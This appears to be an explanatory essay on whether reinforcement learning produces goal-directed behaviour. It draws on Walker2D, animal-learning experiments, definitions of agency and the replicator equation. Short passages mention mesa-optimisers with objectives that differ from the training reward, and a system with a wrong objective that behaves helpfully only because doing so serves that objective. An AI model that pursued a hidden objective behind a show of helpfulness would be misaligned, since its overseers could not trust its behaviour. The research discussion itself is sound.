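# Does trial-and-error reinforcement learning produce emergent goal-directed behaviour?

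## How reinforcement learning works by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a training program lets a second program act, scores the results, and adjusts the second program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Unlike supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, it does not require a correct answer for each training example. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI companies use it to turn programs that predict text into assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks.

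Systems trained this way often behave as if they wanted something. A simulated body whose score depends mainly on forward speed will learn to jump hurdles and crouch under platforms if the course is suitable, and an onlooker naturally describes it as trying to reach the far end. Whether that description is true, and in what sense, is a version of an older question about natural selection, since eyes and wings look made for a purpose even though the process that produced them had no goal. The answer depends a good deal on how training works.

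### One walker, one training cycle

A standard practice problem is the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a physics simulation of a two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. The robot has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, with a motor at each of its six joints. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the simulator produces an observation of 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six joints, the rate at which each of these is changing, and the torso's forward speed.

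The policy uses those 17 numbers to choose an action, here six torques, one for each hinge. It is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its output is a set of probabilities over actions, from which one action is drawn. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) trained a walker of similar build. Their network produced the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program drew the torques from that curve. The same posture can therefore lead to slightly different movements. This variation is the "trial" in trial and error, and researchers call it exploration.

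The simulator then advances the body by 0.008 seconds, and a few lines of code compute the reward, a single number. In Walker2D, the reward is one point for staying up, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for using the motors. The episode ends early if the torso drops too low or tips too far. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds. The body then returns to a standing start.

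What training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over the episode, and the difference between reward and return matters. A walker that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects 1,000 points. One that walks at a metre per second collects nearly 2,000. One that hurls itself forward at two metres per second and crashes after 50 steps collects 150, even though it was earning three points a step, more than either of the others. Most methods also discount, which means that they count later rewards for less:

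$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

After collecting each batch of experience, the computer updated the policy. Heess and colleagues used batches of 64,000 time steps for their walker on flat ground. A second network, trained alongside the policy, predicted how much return to expect from each situation. The update shifted the policy's weights so that actions followed by a better return than predicted became more probable, and actions followed by a worse one became less probable. Policy gradient methods share this idea. A penalty kept any one round from changing the policy too much. The computer then collected a new batch with the altered policy and repeated the process. Nobody demonstrated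 a step, and the reward had no term for knees or for putting one foot in front of the other.

Selection of this kind can only work on behaviour that occurs. Heess and colleagues point out that their walker had to clear some obstacles by chance before training could make clearing them more likely, and that this is extremely unlikely if every hurdle is tall. In their experiments, a policy trained on a course where the hurdles gradually grew taller improved faster than one trained on a random mix of high and low hurdles. A walker that has learned to stand still can get stuck for a similar reason. If every stride it attempts ends in a fall, it scores more by standing still for the safe 1,000 points, so training makes it stand more reliably.

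The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. In reinforcement learning the policy helps to determine this distribution, so early batches consist largely of falls and later ones of strides. If the trained policy then meets situations that differ from these, researchers call the change distribution shift. To test for it, Heess and colleagues trained some policies on flat ground and others on hurdles. They then changed the floor's friction, added rubble, altered the strength of the motors and tilted the ground, without giving the policies any direct information about the changes. The hurdle-trained policies had a clear advantage in some of these tests, though the comparison rests on a few representative policies and shows a trend at most. The network gives an output for any 17 input numbers, but training has directly shaped that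 output only for the kinds of input that training produced. For other inputs, the output depends on how the network generalises.

### Where the reward goes

The 17 numbers the walker receives do not include the reward. The simulator passes the reward to the training program, which uses it only to compute the update. Once training is over, an engineer could delete the reward code, or reverse the reward's sign so that every forward step lost points, and the walker would walk exactly as before unless training resumed.

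Walker2D also leaves the body's horizontal position out of the observation by default. The forward part of the reward, summed over an episode, is the distance covered multiplied by a constant. The policy therefore never observes the distance that accounts for most of the difference between a good episode and one in which the walker only avoids falling. It does observe its forward speed, so a network could in principle compute something close to its own reward. Finding out whether any network does so requires examining its internals, not just the structure of the training loop.

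Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, based a 2022 essay on this point. He argues that reward in policy gradient training serves to change the network, and he objects to textbooks that describe the trained agent as something that seeks reward. He suggests reading "cognition-updater" in place of "reward" to remove the word's overtones of pleasure. His description of how training works is hard to dispute. His further claim, that trained agents will mostly not come to value reward, needs evidence about what networks learn, because a network can internally represent a quantity it never receives as input.

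In engineering practice, policies usually do not observe reward, but there are exceptions. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), a paper on problems where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, notes that learning set-ups sometimes let actions depend on past rewards, and that the literature then tacitly treats the reward as another observation. A policy with memory could then respond to its rewards during an episode without any change to its weights. Anyone whose argument assumes that the policy does not observe reward therefore has to check that this is true in the case at hand.

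### Thorndike's cats and Skinner's selection

The idea is much older than computers. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats into boxes with trick latches. *Thorndike's Law 2.0*, a paper on dopamine and learning, describes how the cats explored and pawed until the door opened, and how after repeated trials they opened it quickly without first exploring. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) generalised this into the law of effect. Responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur in it. Responses closely followed by discomfort become less likely to recur. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. If "satisfaction" is replaced with "a better return than predicted", the law comes close to describing a policy gradient update.

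Thorndike also saw that delayed rewards make learning harder. He wrote that if turning a button opened the door after one second in one box and after 500 seconds in another, a cat would soon form the habit in the first box and almost certainly never in the second. The walker's designers face the same problem, because a fall may result from a torque applied half a second earlier, with dozens of torques in between that did not contribute. Engineers deal with this by summing rewards over time and comparing the sum with a prediction.

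The psychologist Eliot Hearst interpreted Thorndike's satisfaction as a catalyst that strengthened the bond between situation and response without becoming part of what the animal learned, so the cat did not come to expect anything. Satisfaction in this sense closely resembles a reward that changes the policy without becoming part of it. But unlike the walker, the cat can see and smell its reward, so it has a chance to learn about the outcome.

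*Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) still calls the law of effect foundational to behavioural science, but treats the claim that reward also makes behaviour less variable as less well established. In some experiments variants of a behaviour die out, while in others even dominant behaviours rise and fall in frequency. In the walker that Heess and colleagues trained, the network also outputs the spread of the bell curve, so the updates that shift the average movement can also narrow or widen the range of future trials.

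In *Selection by Consequences*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner (1981) compared this kind of learning to Darwinian natural selection. He argued that a single mode of causation underlies the natural selection of species, the evolution of cultures, and operant conditioning, his term for the strengthening of an individual's behaviour by its consequences. At each level, variations arise and their consequences determine which of them last. Of the three processes, only operant conditioning is fast enough to watch, and Skinner called it "selection in progress".

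He concluded that "only past consequences figure in selection." By his account, a species has eyes because earlier members that saw better were more likely to pass on the variation, not so that its current members can see better. Similarly, the consequences of a learned act are "not what the behavior is now for" and merely resemble the consequences that shaped it. Applied to the walker, this means that it swings its leg because similar swings moved it forward in earlier batches, not in order to move forward now.

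This is clearly right about where the gait came from. Skinner also anticipated the objection that a learner must keep a record of past consequences and consult it. He argued that rewards change people, who then behave differently without looking up copies of those rewards. This describes a trained network well, since it keeps no log of its rewards, only the weights they helped to set. But the description doesn't specify what kind of change the rewards produce. The new weights might amount to a set of reflexes, or to a mechanism that predicts outcomes and picks actions accordingly. If they amount to such a mechanism, talk of purpose would refer to something in the network now. A process without foresight can produce a mechanism of this kind, as natural selection did in humans.

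Skinner also described a form of distribution shift, in which inherited behaviour worked well only under conditions fairly similar to those that had selected it. In a new preface to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, he wrote that natural selection prepares an organism only for "a future that resembles the selecting past", and that operant conditioning partly corrected this by letting the individual go on learning. The walker normally can't make this correction, because its weights stay fixed after training. When the floor changes, it still relies on what it learned on the old one.

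### Language models begin with human text

The walker's network starts from random weights, so it flails at first. Today's language models, by contrast, begin reinforcement learning after developers have trained them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. During reinforcement learning, the policy takes the text so far and gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An episode may be one answer or a long task in which the model runs programs and reads the results. The reward may come from human ratings, from another model that imitates such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The model often receives only one reward, at the end, for thousands of tokens.

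Exploration therefore relies much less on chance. The walker has to stumble on its first stride, whereas a pretrained model asked for a proof already produces text that looks like a proof, so there are good attempts to reinforce from the start. This makes it harder to tell what selection contributed. When a language model shows a purposeful-looking habit after reinforcement learning, the training may have built the habit, or it may have made more frequent a habit that was already in the human-written text.

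A pretrained network also starts reinforcement learning with concepts from human writing, which is full of exams, graders, bribes and cheats, and includes a good deal about how people train AI. In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training would have no more reason to think "putting the trash away will lead to reward" than "putting the trash away will lead to the wall being blue". In a note dated 2025, he conceded that he had not understood how pretraining would make such reasoning available from the outset. He now writes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts from people's ratings, may well reinforce this reasoning, and that the question has to be settled by evidence. The model's input still doesn't normally include the reward number, but it can include a task description that explains the standard used to score the work.

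### Three separate questions

The walker's return rose from 150 to 2,000, which shows that repeated trial and selection produced competent behaviour, at least within the training distribution.

We can't tell from the return whether behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it depends on an outcome and would change if the outcome, or the way to reach it, changed. A set of well-tuned reflexes and a network that predicts where its next step will land could both get a return of 2,000.

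If the network has a goal, it may not be the one the designer meant. Striding and covering ground happen together in every training episode, so a network that aimed at either would earn the same reward. On a treadmill, the walker could stride without covering ground.

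## What counts as goal-directed behaviour

A walker on a treadmill would have a reason to step off if it aimed to cover ground, but not if it aimed only to stride. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to use differences like this to define goal-directed behaviour. Their definitions conflict even when applied to four fairly simple systems.

A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warmer. A heat-seeking missile steers towards the hottest object in its view. A game-playing program could use a table that lists the best move for every possible situation, so that it only has to find the right row.

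The digger wasp is a more complicated case. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in alone. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket inside, where her larva will eat it. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short way off while a wasp was in her burrow. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in alone again. Fabre did this some forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Wasps from another colony pulled it straight in after two or three rounds, a result that retellings tend to leave out.

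### Persistence

A system is persistent if it reaches the same end from many starting points and after many kinds of disturbance. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful on roughly these grounds, because it keeps correcting its course according to how far off it is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a broader version by the AI researcher Alex Flint, who counts any part of the world as an "optimising system" if it reliably tends towards one of a few end states.

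The missile is persistent, and so is the thermostat, which runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. The wasp persists in bringing the cricket to the entrance, but one experimenter could keep her from ever getting it inside.

Persistence is too broad a criterion, because a marble in a bowl also meets it. The marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts, and rolls back if someone nudges it. Persistence also doesn't identify what has the goal. Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its surroundings.

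### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. He holds that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

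He himself raises the obvious objection that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. He answers that the stance adds no predictive power here, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up the desire to match. The stance does help us predict what a chess program will do. A typical position allows many legal moves, and asking which of them would help the program win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen.

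Dennett argues that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it predicts is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. He therefore denies that goals are just a convenience for observers who know too little physics.

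Dennett treats the thermostat as a degenerate case because very little about it is specific to heat. The same device, wired to different parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* excludes the thermostat more firmly by requiring that a goal unite cases that no single mechanism covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, triggered by many different sensations, and probably no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases, but they can all be described as wanting food. The thermostat fails this condition because one switch accounts for everything it does.

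The intentional stance predicts the behaviour of Fabre's wasp well on her first trip and badly by her tenth, since a rational agent would have stopped checking the burrow. The lookup table is a harder case for Dennett, because to anyone who hasn't read the list, it plays like an agent that wants to win. But such a table would be huge. Even if each of the walker's 17 observations could take only ten values, a complete table would need 10<sup>17</sup> rows. So if the stance predicts a system well across a rich environment, the system almost certainly contains something more compact than a list, and Dennett himself argues that his criterion severely limits what a true believer can be like inside.

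### Devaluation experiments with rats

Psychologists who study animal learning use a stricter criterion and have an experiment to test for it. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goals, summarises the two conditions that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed for a goal-directed action. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). A habit, which is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded there before, meets neither condition.

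A rat that presses a lever for food could be doing either. Christopher Adams and Dickinson found a way to tell in 1981, and *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. After one group ate the pellets, the experimenters made them ill with injections of lithium chloride, until those rats ate fewer pellets. A control group also ate the pellets and was made ill, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing.

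The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less. The final stage withheld the pellets, so the rats could not have learned by pressing that the lever now delivered pellets they disliked. To press less, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. A companion test changes the link between pressing and pellets, but not the pellets' value, by delivering pellets whether or not the rat presses.

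Adams later found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training, but after extensive training they keep pressing for food they no longer want. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this result as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but there are exceptions. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after eight days of training but not after two or sixteen. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had just drunk alcohol still pressed less for it after at least 100 sessions.

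Balleine and colleagues also found that a devaluation test can give different results for two actions in the same sequence. Thirsty rats had to press a lever and pull a chain to get sucrose solution, half of them in that order and half in the reverse order. Rats injected once with lithium chloride straight after a sucrose session performed the second action less often the next day than rats injected six hours after the session, but they performed the first action no less often. The first action dropped only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test. The researchers attribute the quick drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which anticipating the reward energises whatever behaviour comes just before it. If they are right, a behaviour can pass a devaluation test without the rat using any knowledge of what the behaviour leads to. It also makes little sense to ask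 whether a rat is goal-directed in general, rather than whether a particular action depends on a particular outcome.

Many researchers now connect the two kinds of behaviour with two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good the results are, so it can work out a new choice when a result changes value. A model-free learner stores only how well each action has worked in each situation. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* warns that no coherent theory yet explains how the two systems work together, and that researchers use the terms confusingly.

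If engineers reversed the walker's reward, it would keep walking, as an overtrained rat might, but this wouldn't show whether it has a goal. The rat had tasted the pellets and felt ill, while nothing in the 17 numbers the walker receives could indicate that its reward had changed. A fair test must give the policy some way to receive information about the outcome.

The thermostat has such a channel in its dial. If someone turns the dial down, the thermostat stops heating the room to the old temperature. But if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so it responds to a new target but not to a new link between action and outcome. Fabre tried something close to devaluation on his wasps. He took the prey and the egg out of a burrow while a wasp was closing it. She went in to look, then came out and finished sealing the empty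 burrow.

### A causal definition

Kenton and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, generalised this idea by defining agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough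 trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be.

The mouse would also adapt if the ice changed. The experimenter can test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake by making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse only wanted cheese, it would then stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position had been a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, with enough interventions of this kind, an algorithm can identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to each change.

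By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built a different device for a different heater. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. After training, most policies won't adapt if their actions start to have different effects, because their weights are frozen. The training process would have produced a different policy for a different world, so the policy and training process together count as an agent, while the policy alone generally does not. They conclude that much of a simple agent's goal-directedness often comes from the process that created it.

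That answers the question of whose goal it is, but only for policies that can't learn about a change from their observations. If a language model reads in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stops using it, the model has adapted to a change in what its actions do without any update to its weights.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. They also criticise the causal definition because its answer for the same situation can change with how a researcher draws the diagram. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent when the diagram includes separate variables for the rules governing the ice and the cheese, but not when those variables are left out.

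Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes. For every level of success at $U$ that is possible, they construct a model policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. When there is only one decision, these model policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

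where $s$ is the situation, $d$ the action, and $\beta$ a number for how strongly the action depends on $U$. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random. As $\beta$ rises, the model picks the best action more and more reliably. The score of a real policy $\pi$ is the amount by which the best of these models predicts its actions better than random guessing does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid s_D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

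The sum is over the policy's decisions $D$, where $s_D$ is the policy's observation at decision $D$ and $n_D$ is the number of available actions.

For example, a mouse might see cheese on its left or right and go towards it 80 per cent of the time. $U$ is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. The best-fitting model also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, when $\beta = \ln 2$. Its average log-probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a model that gives each direction equal probability averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that chose at random would score zero. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. So would one that always ran away from the cheese, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note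 that a simple change of sign would mark that mouse as aiming to miss the cheese.

They tried the measure on a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best fitted the policy, and the score for that function stayed between 32 and 35 throughout. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better, even though the policy was optimal for the official reward.

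The score depends on the situations in which someone measures it. Fabre's wasp would score high for getting crickets underground on an ordinary day, and much lower when Fabre interfered. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour after the situation changes. The perfect lookup table gets the maximum score if each of its moves is the only best one. The measure also can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer one.

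### Does all behaviour maximise something?

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that its behaviour is goal-directed. This is a well-known objection to every definition of goal-directed behaviour that refers to maximising. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised it in response to claims about coherence arguments in decision theory. According to these arguments, an agent does best by its own standards if it assigns consistent values to outcomes and maximises their expected sum. Many people took this to imply that advanced AI systems would pursue goals, and Shah replied that it doesn't. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning in steps.

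The first step is easy to prove. Let $h^*$ be everything the system in fact does, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any system's behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts this, giving the example of a creature that just twitches, but it argues against Shah's wider conclusion.

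The objection is logically sound, and it rules out "maximises some utility function" as a definition. It is much weaker against definitions that fix the candidate goal in advance. The function above can only be written down after the twitching is over, so it can't predict the next twitch. The lectern's desire to stay put had the same flaw. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Kenton and colleagues would change what twitching leads to and see whether the twitching changed.

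A drawback of these replies is that someone has to choose the variables. If the utility function can be any function of a policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore reveal little. *The Veto Variable* (2026) regards this dependence on candidate goals as an advantage, because it makes the interpretation explicit. That seems right, provided that anyone who reports a score also reports the candidate goals.

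### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A trained network would count as one if it predicted the results of several plans and chose among them by some standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its standard the mesa-objective, which may differ from the reward used in training.

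This criterion excludes a bottle cap, which can be assigned a trivial utility function but contains no representation of "behave like a bottle cap". It also excludes a lookup table, however well it plays. A basic heat-seeking missile fails because it turns towards heat without comparing alternatives, but a missile that computed several trajectories and picked the best would pass.

The definition may be too narrow. An animal that learned which of its actions lead to food, and stopped taking them when the food went bad, would meet the psychologists' criterion even if it never compared two plans. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Hubinger also called optimisation notoriously difficult to define in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

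### What a thing was selected for

Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" only for what a system searches for, and "purpose" for what something else optimised it to do. The philosopher Larry Wright analysed this second sense in his 1973 article *Functions*. On his account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only pumping is the function.

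Human design, natural selection and reinforcement learning all satisfy the "because" in Wright's definition. The function of the walker's leg swing is therefore to move it forward, since training kept the swings that did so. Skinner used the same kind of history to deny that behaviour is "now for" its past consequences, whereas Wright held that being "for" something means having such a history. They could agree on every fact about the walker's training and still disagree about what "for" means.

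Christopher Boorse gave an example of an effect that explains why something persists but is not its function. Gas leaks from a broken hose and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it, so the break remains. Later philosophers responded by requiring that functions arise from selection among competing variants that reproduce. A policy gradient raises the probability of some actions and lowers that of others, so training at least resembles this kind of selection.

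Every behaviour that training reinforced for its results has a function in this sense, whether the network contains a plan or a set of reflexes. Function depends entirely on history. If someone chose the rows of a lookup table because they win games, the table has the function of winning. An identical table produced by chance would play the same moves but have no function.

| | Thermostat | Digger wasp | Basic heat-seeking missile | Perfect lookup table |
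|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent? | Yes, within the heater's power | Partly | Yes, while the target is in view | Yes, in every listed situation |
| Do ascribed goals predict it? | Barely better than describing the switch | Yes, until someone interferes | Yes, if the goal is "reach the hottest object" | Yes, for anyone without the list |
| Sensitive to the outcome's value and the link to it? | To value only, through the dial | Not when sealing an emptied burrow | No | Only if the rows cover the change |
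| Would it adapt its policy? | No, but its designers would | Some wasps drop the inspection | No, but its designers would | No, but its compiler might |
| Does it search over outcomes? | No | Fabre's trials give no sign of it | No | No |
| What was it selected for? | Keeping a set temperature | Feeding larvae | Hitting aircraft | Winning, if someone chose the rows for that |

### Four tests for trained policies

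Current practice combines these ideas into one rating, which is harder to interpret than four separate tests. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that gives an AI system the lowest rating for purpose if it has no representation of a goal and merely reacts, and higher ratings the longer it maintains a goal.

Robustness to disturbance is the easiest criterion to measure. An experimenter pushes the body, changes the starting position or alters the ground, and records how often the policy still reaches the supposed goal. The tests should include kinds of disturbance that were absent from training. Success is weak evidence of a goal, because even a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a push. Failure is stronger evidence against one, unless the disturbance made the supposed goal physically unreachable.

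The test for response to a changed goal is adapted from the rat experiments. The experimenter changes the value or location of the outcome, or the action that leads to it, and lets the policy observe the change without further training. A goal-directed policy should act differently straight away. The change has to concern the outcome itself. If an instruction counted as a change, a system that drops its task whenever someone tells it to would look flexible in this test, but aimless in the part of Chiappetta and Mahari's protocol that checks whether a system resists adversarial redirection.

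Researchers can't establish from behaviour alone that a system has an internal representation of the outcome. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a practical reason to look for one: a system with the wrong objective may still behave helpfully because helpful behaviour serves that objective. Researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the network that tracks the outcome. They then have to alter that pattern and check whether the behaviour changes to match, since a network can carry information it never uses.

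An experimenter can find out which goal a policy has by seeing what it competently pursues in a new situation where two ends that always coincided in training no longer do. On a treadmill, for example, a walker can stride without covering ground. If it falls over, the test shows only that its skill didn't transfer. If it steps off and carries on down the room, covering ground is the better description of its goal. If it strides smoothly in place for as long as the belt runs, its behaviour fits a goal of striding, but it also fits a set of reflexes. Distinguishing the two would require changing the goal or looking inside the network.

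## How trial, selection and replication appear in the learning rule

The same kind of update produced the walker whether it contains a goal or only reflexes. Darwinian explanations require that individuals vary, that some variants do better than others, and that those variants leave more copies. Policy gradient training has a counterpart to each. Variation comes from the policy drawing its actions at random. Selection occurs when the training program compares the reward that follows with the average. Replication occurs when the program makes above-average actions more probable, so they appear more often in the next batch.

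Some engineers design their training in evolutionary terms. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to a question, selects among them by majority vote, and uses the novelty of the reasoning to maintain variation. The resemblance to evolution is also mathematical, since in a simple case the learning rule becomes an equation from evolutionary biology.

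### From sampled actions to growing shares

Suppose that the walker starts each episode by picking one of several ready-made gaits, and sticks with it to the end. Gait $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$. For each gait the policy stores an adjustable number $\eta_i$, called a logit, and it converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

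Here $w_i$ is the gait's share, the fraction of episodes in which the walker uses it. The average reward over all episodes is $\bar R = \sum_j w_j r_j$.

A policy gradient method changes each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in that logit would raise $\bar R$. Increasing $\eta_i$ raises the share of gait $i$ and lowers all the others, because shares must add up to one. In calculus terms, the derivative of $w_j$ with respect to $\eta_i$ is $w_i(1-w_i)$ when $j = i$ and $-w_i w_j$ otherwise. Multiplying each derivative by the matching reward and adding them up gives

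$$\frac{\partial \bar R}{\partial \eta_i} = w_i r_i - w_i \sum_j w_j r_j = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

So a gait's logit rises if the gait earns more than average and falls if it earns less. The training program isn't given the values of $r_i$, but it can estimate this gradient by trial. After the walker tries gait $k$, the program subtracts the average reward from the reward the walker earned. It adds $(1 - w_k)$ times the difference to the logit of gait $k$, subtracts $w_i$ times the difference from the logit of every other gait $i$, and scales all the changes by a small step size. Over many trials, these changes average out to the formula above. The formula has $w_i$ in front of the bracket because the walker tries gait $i$ in only that fraction of episodes.

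Whatever the rule for the logits, the shares change at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\left(\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} - \sum_j w_j \frac{d\eta_j}{dt}\right)$$

An ordinary gradient step measures its size by how far the logits move. A variant called the natural gradient measures it by how far the probabilities move, and for this policy the correction cancels the $w_i$ in front of the bracket. Each logit then simply rises at the rate $r_i$, apart from an amount common to all of them, which has no effect on the shares. Putting $r_i$ into the equation for the shares gives

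$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

This is the replicator equation. Biologists read $w_i$ as a type's fraction of a population, $r_i$ as its fitness and $\bar R$ as the average fitness.

The economists Börgers and Sarin (1997) found the same link for a much simpler learner in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, starting from a model of learning that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published in 1951. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the rule. A learner plays action $i$ and receives a payoff $u$ between 0 and 1. It then moves the probability of that action a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1 and shrinks the probability of every other action by the same fraction. The learner computes no gradient and keeps no record of its average payoff. Even a poor action gains a little probability whenever the learner plays it,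 but loses more whenever the learner plays a better one. On average its probability changes by $\alpha\, w_i (u_i - \bar u)$, which is the replicator equation again.

The match becomes exact only as the step size shrinks to zero, and only over a fixed stretch of time. In a working paper with the same title, Börgers and Sarin also give conditions on the learning model and find that when these fail, a second effect, probability matching, mixes with the first.

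### Three gaits over ten rounds

Suppose the three gaits are standing still, shuffling and striding, with starting shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. One round of natural-gradient learning with a step size of one multiplies each gait's share by $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its reward, then rescales the shares to sum to one. In the first round, multiplying raises striding's share to 0.01 × 2.718 = 0.027. The three products sum to 1.275, so striding's new share is 0.027 / 1.275 = 0.021.

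| Round | Standing (0.2) | Shuffling (0.5) | Striding (1.0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 11.6% | 2.1% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 48.7% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 91.7% | 0.95 |

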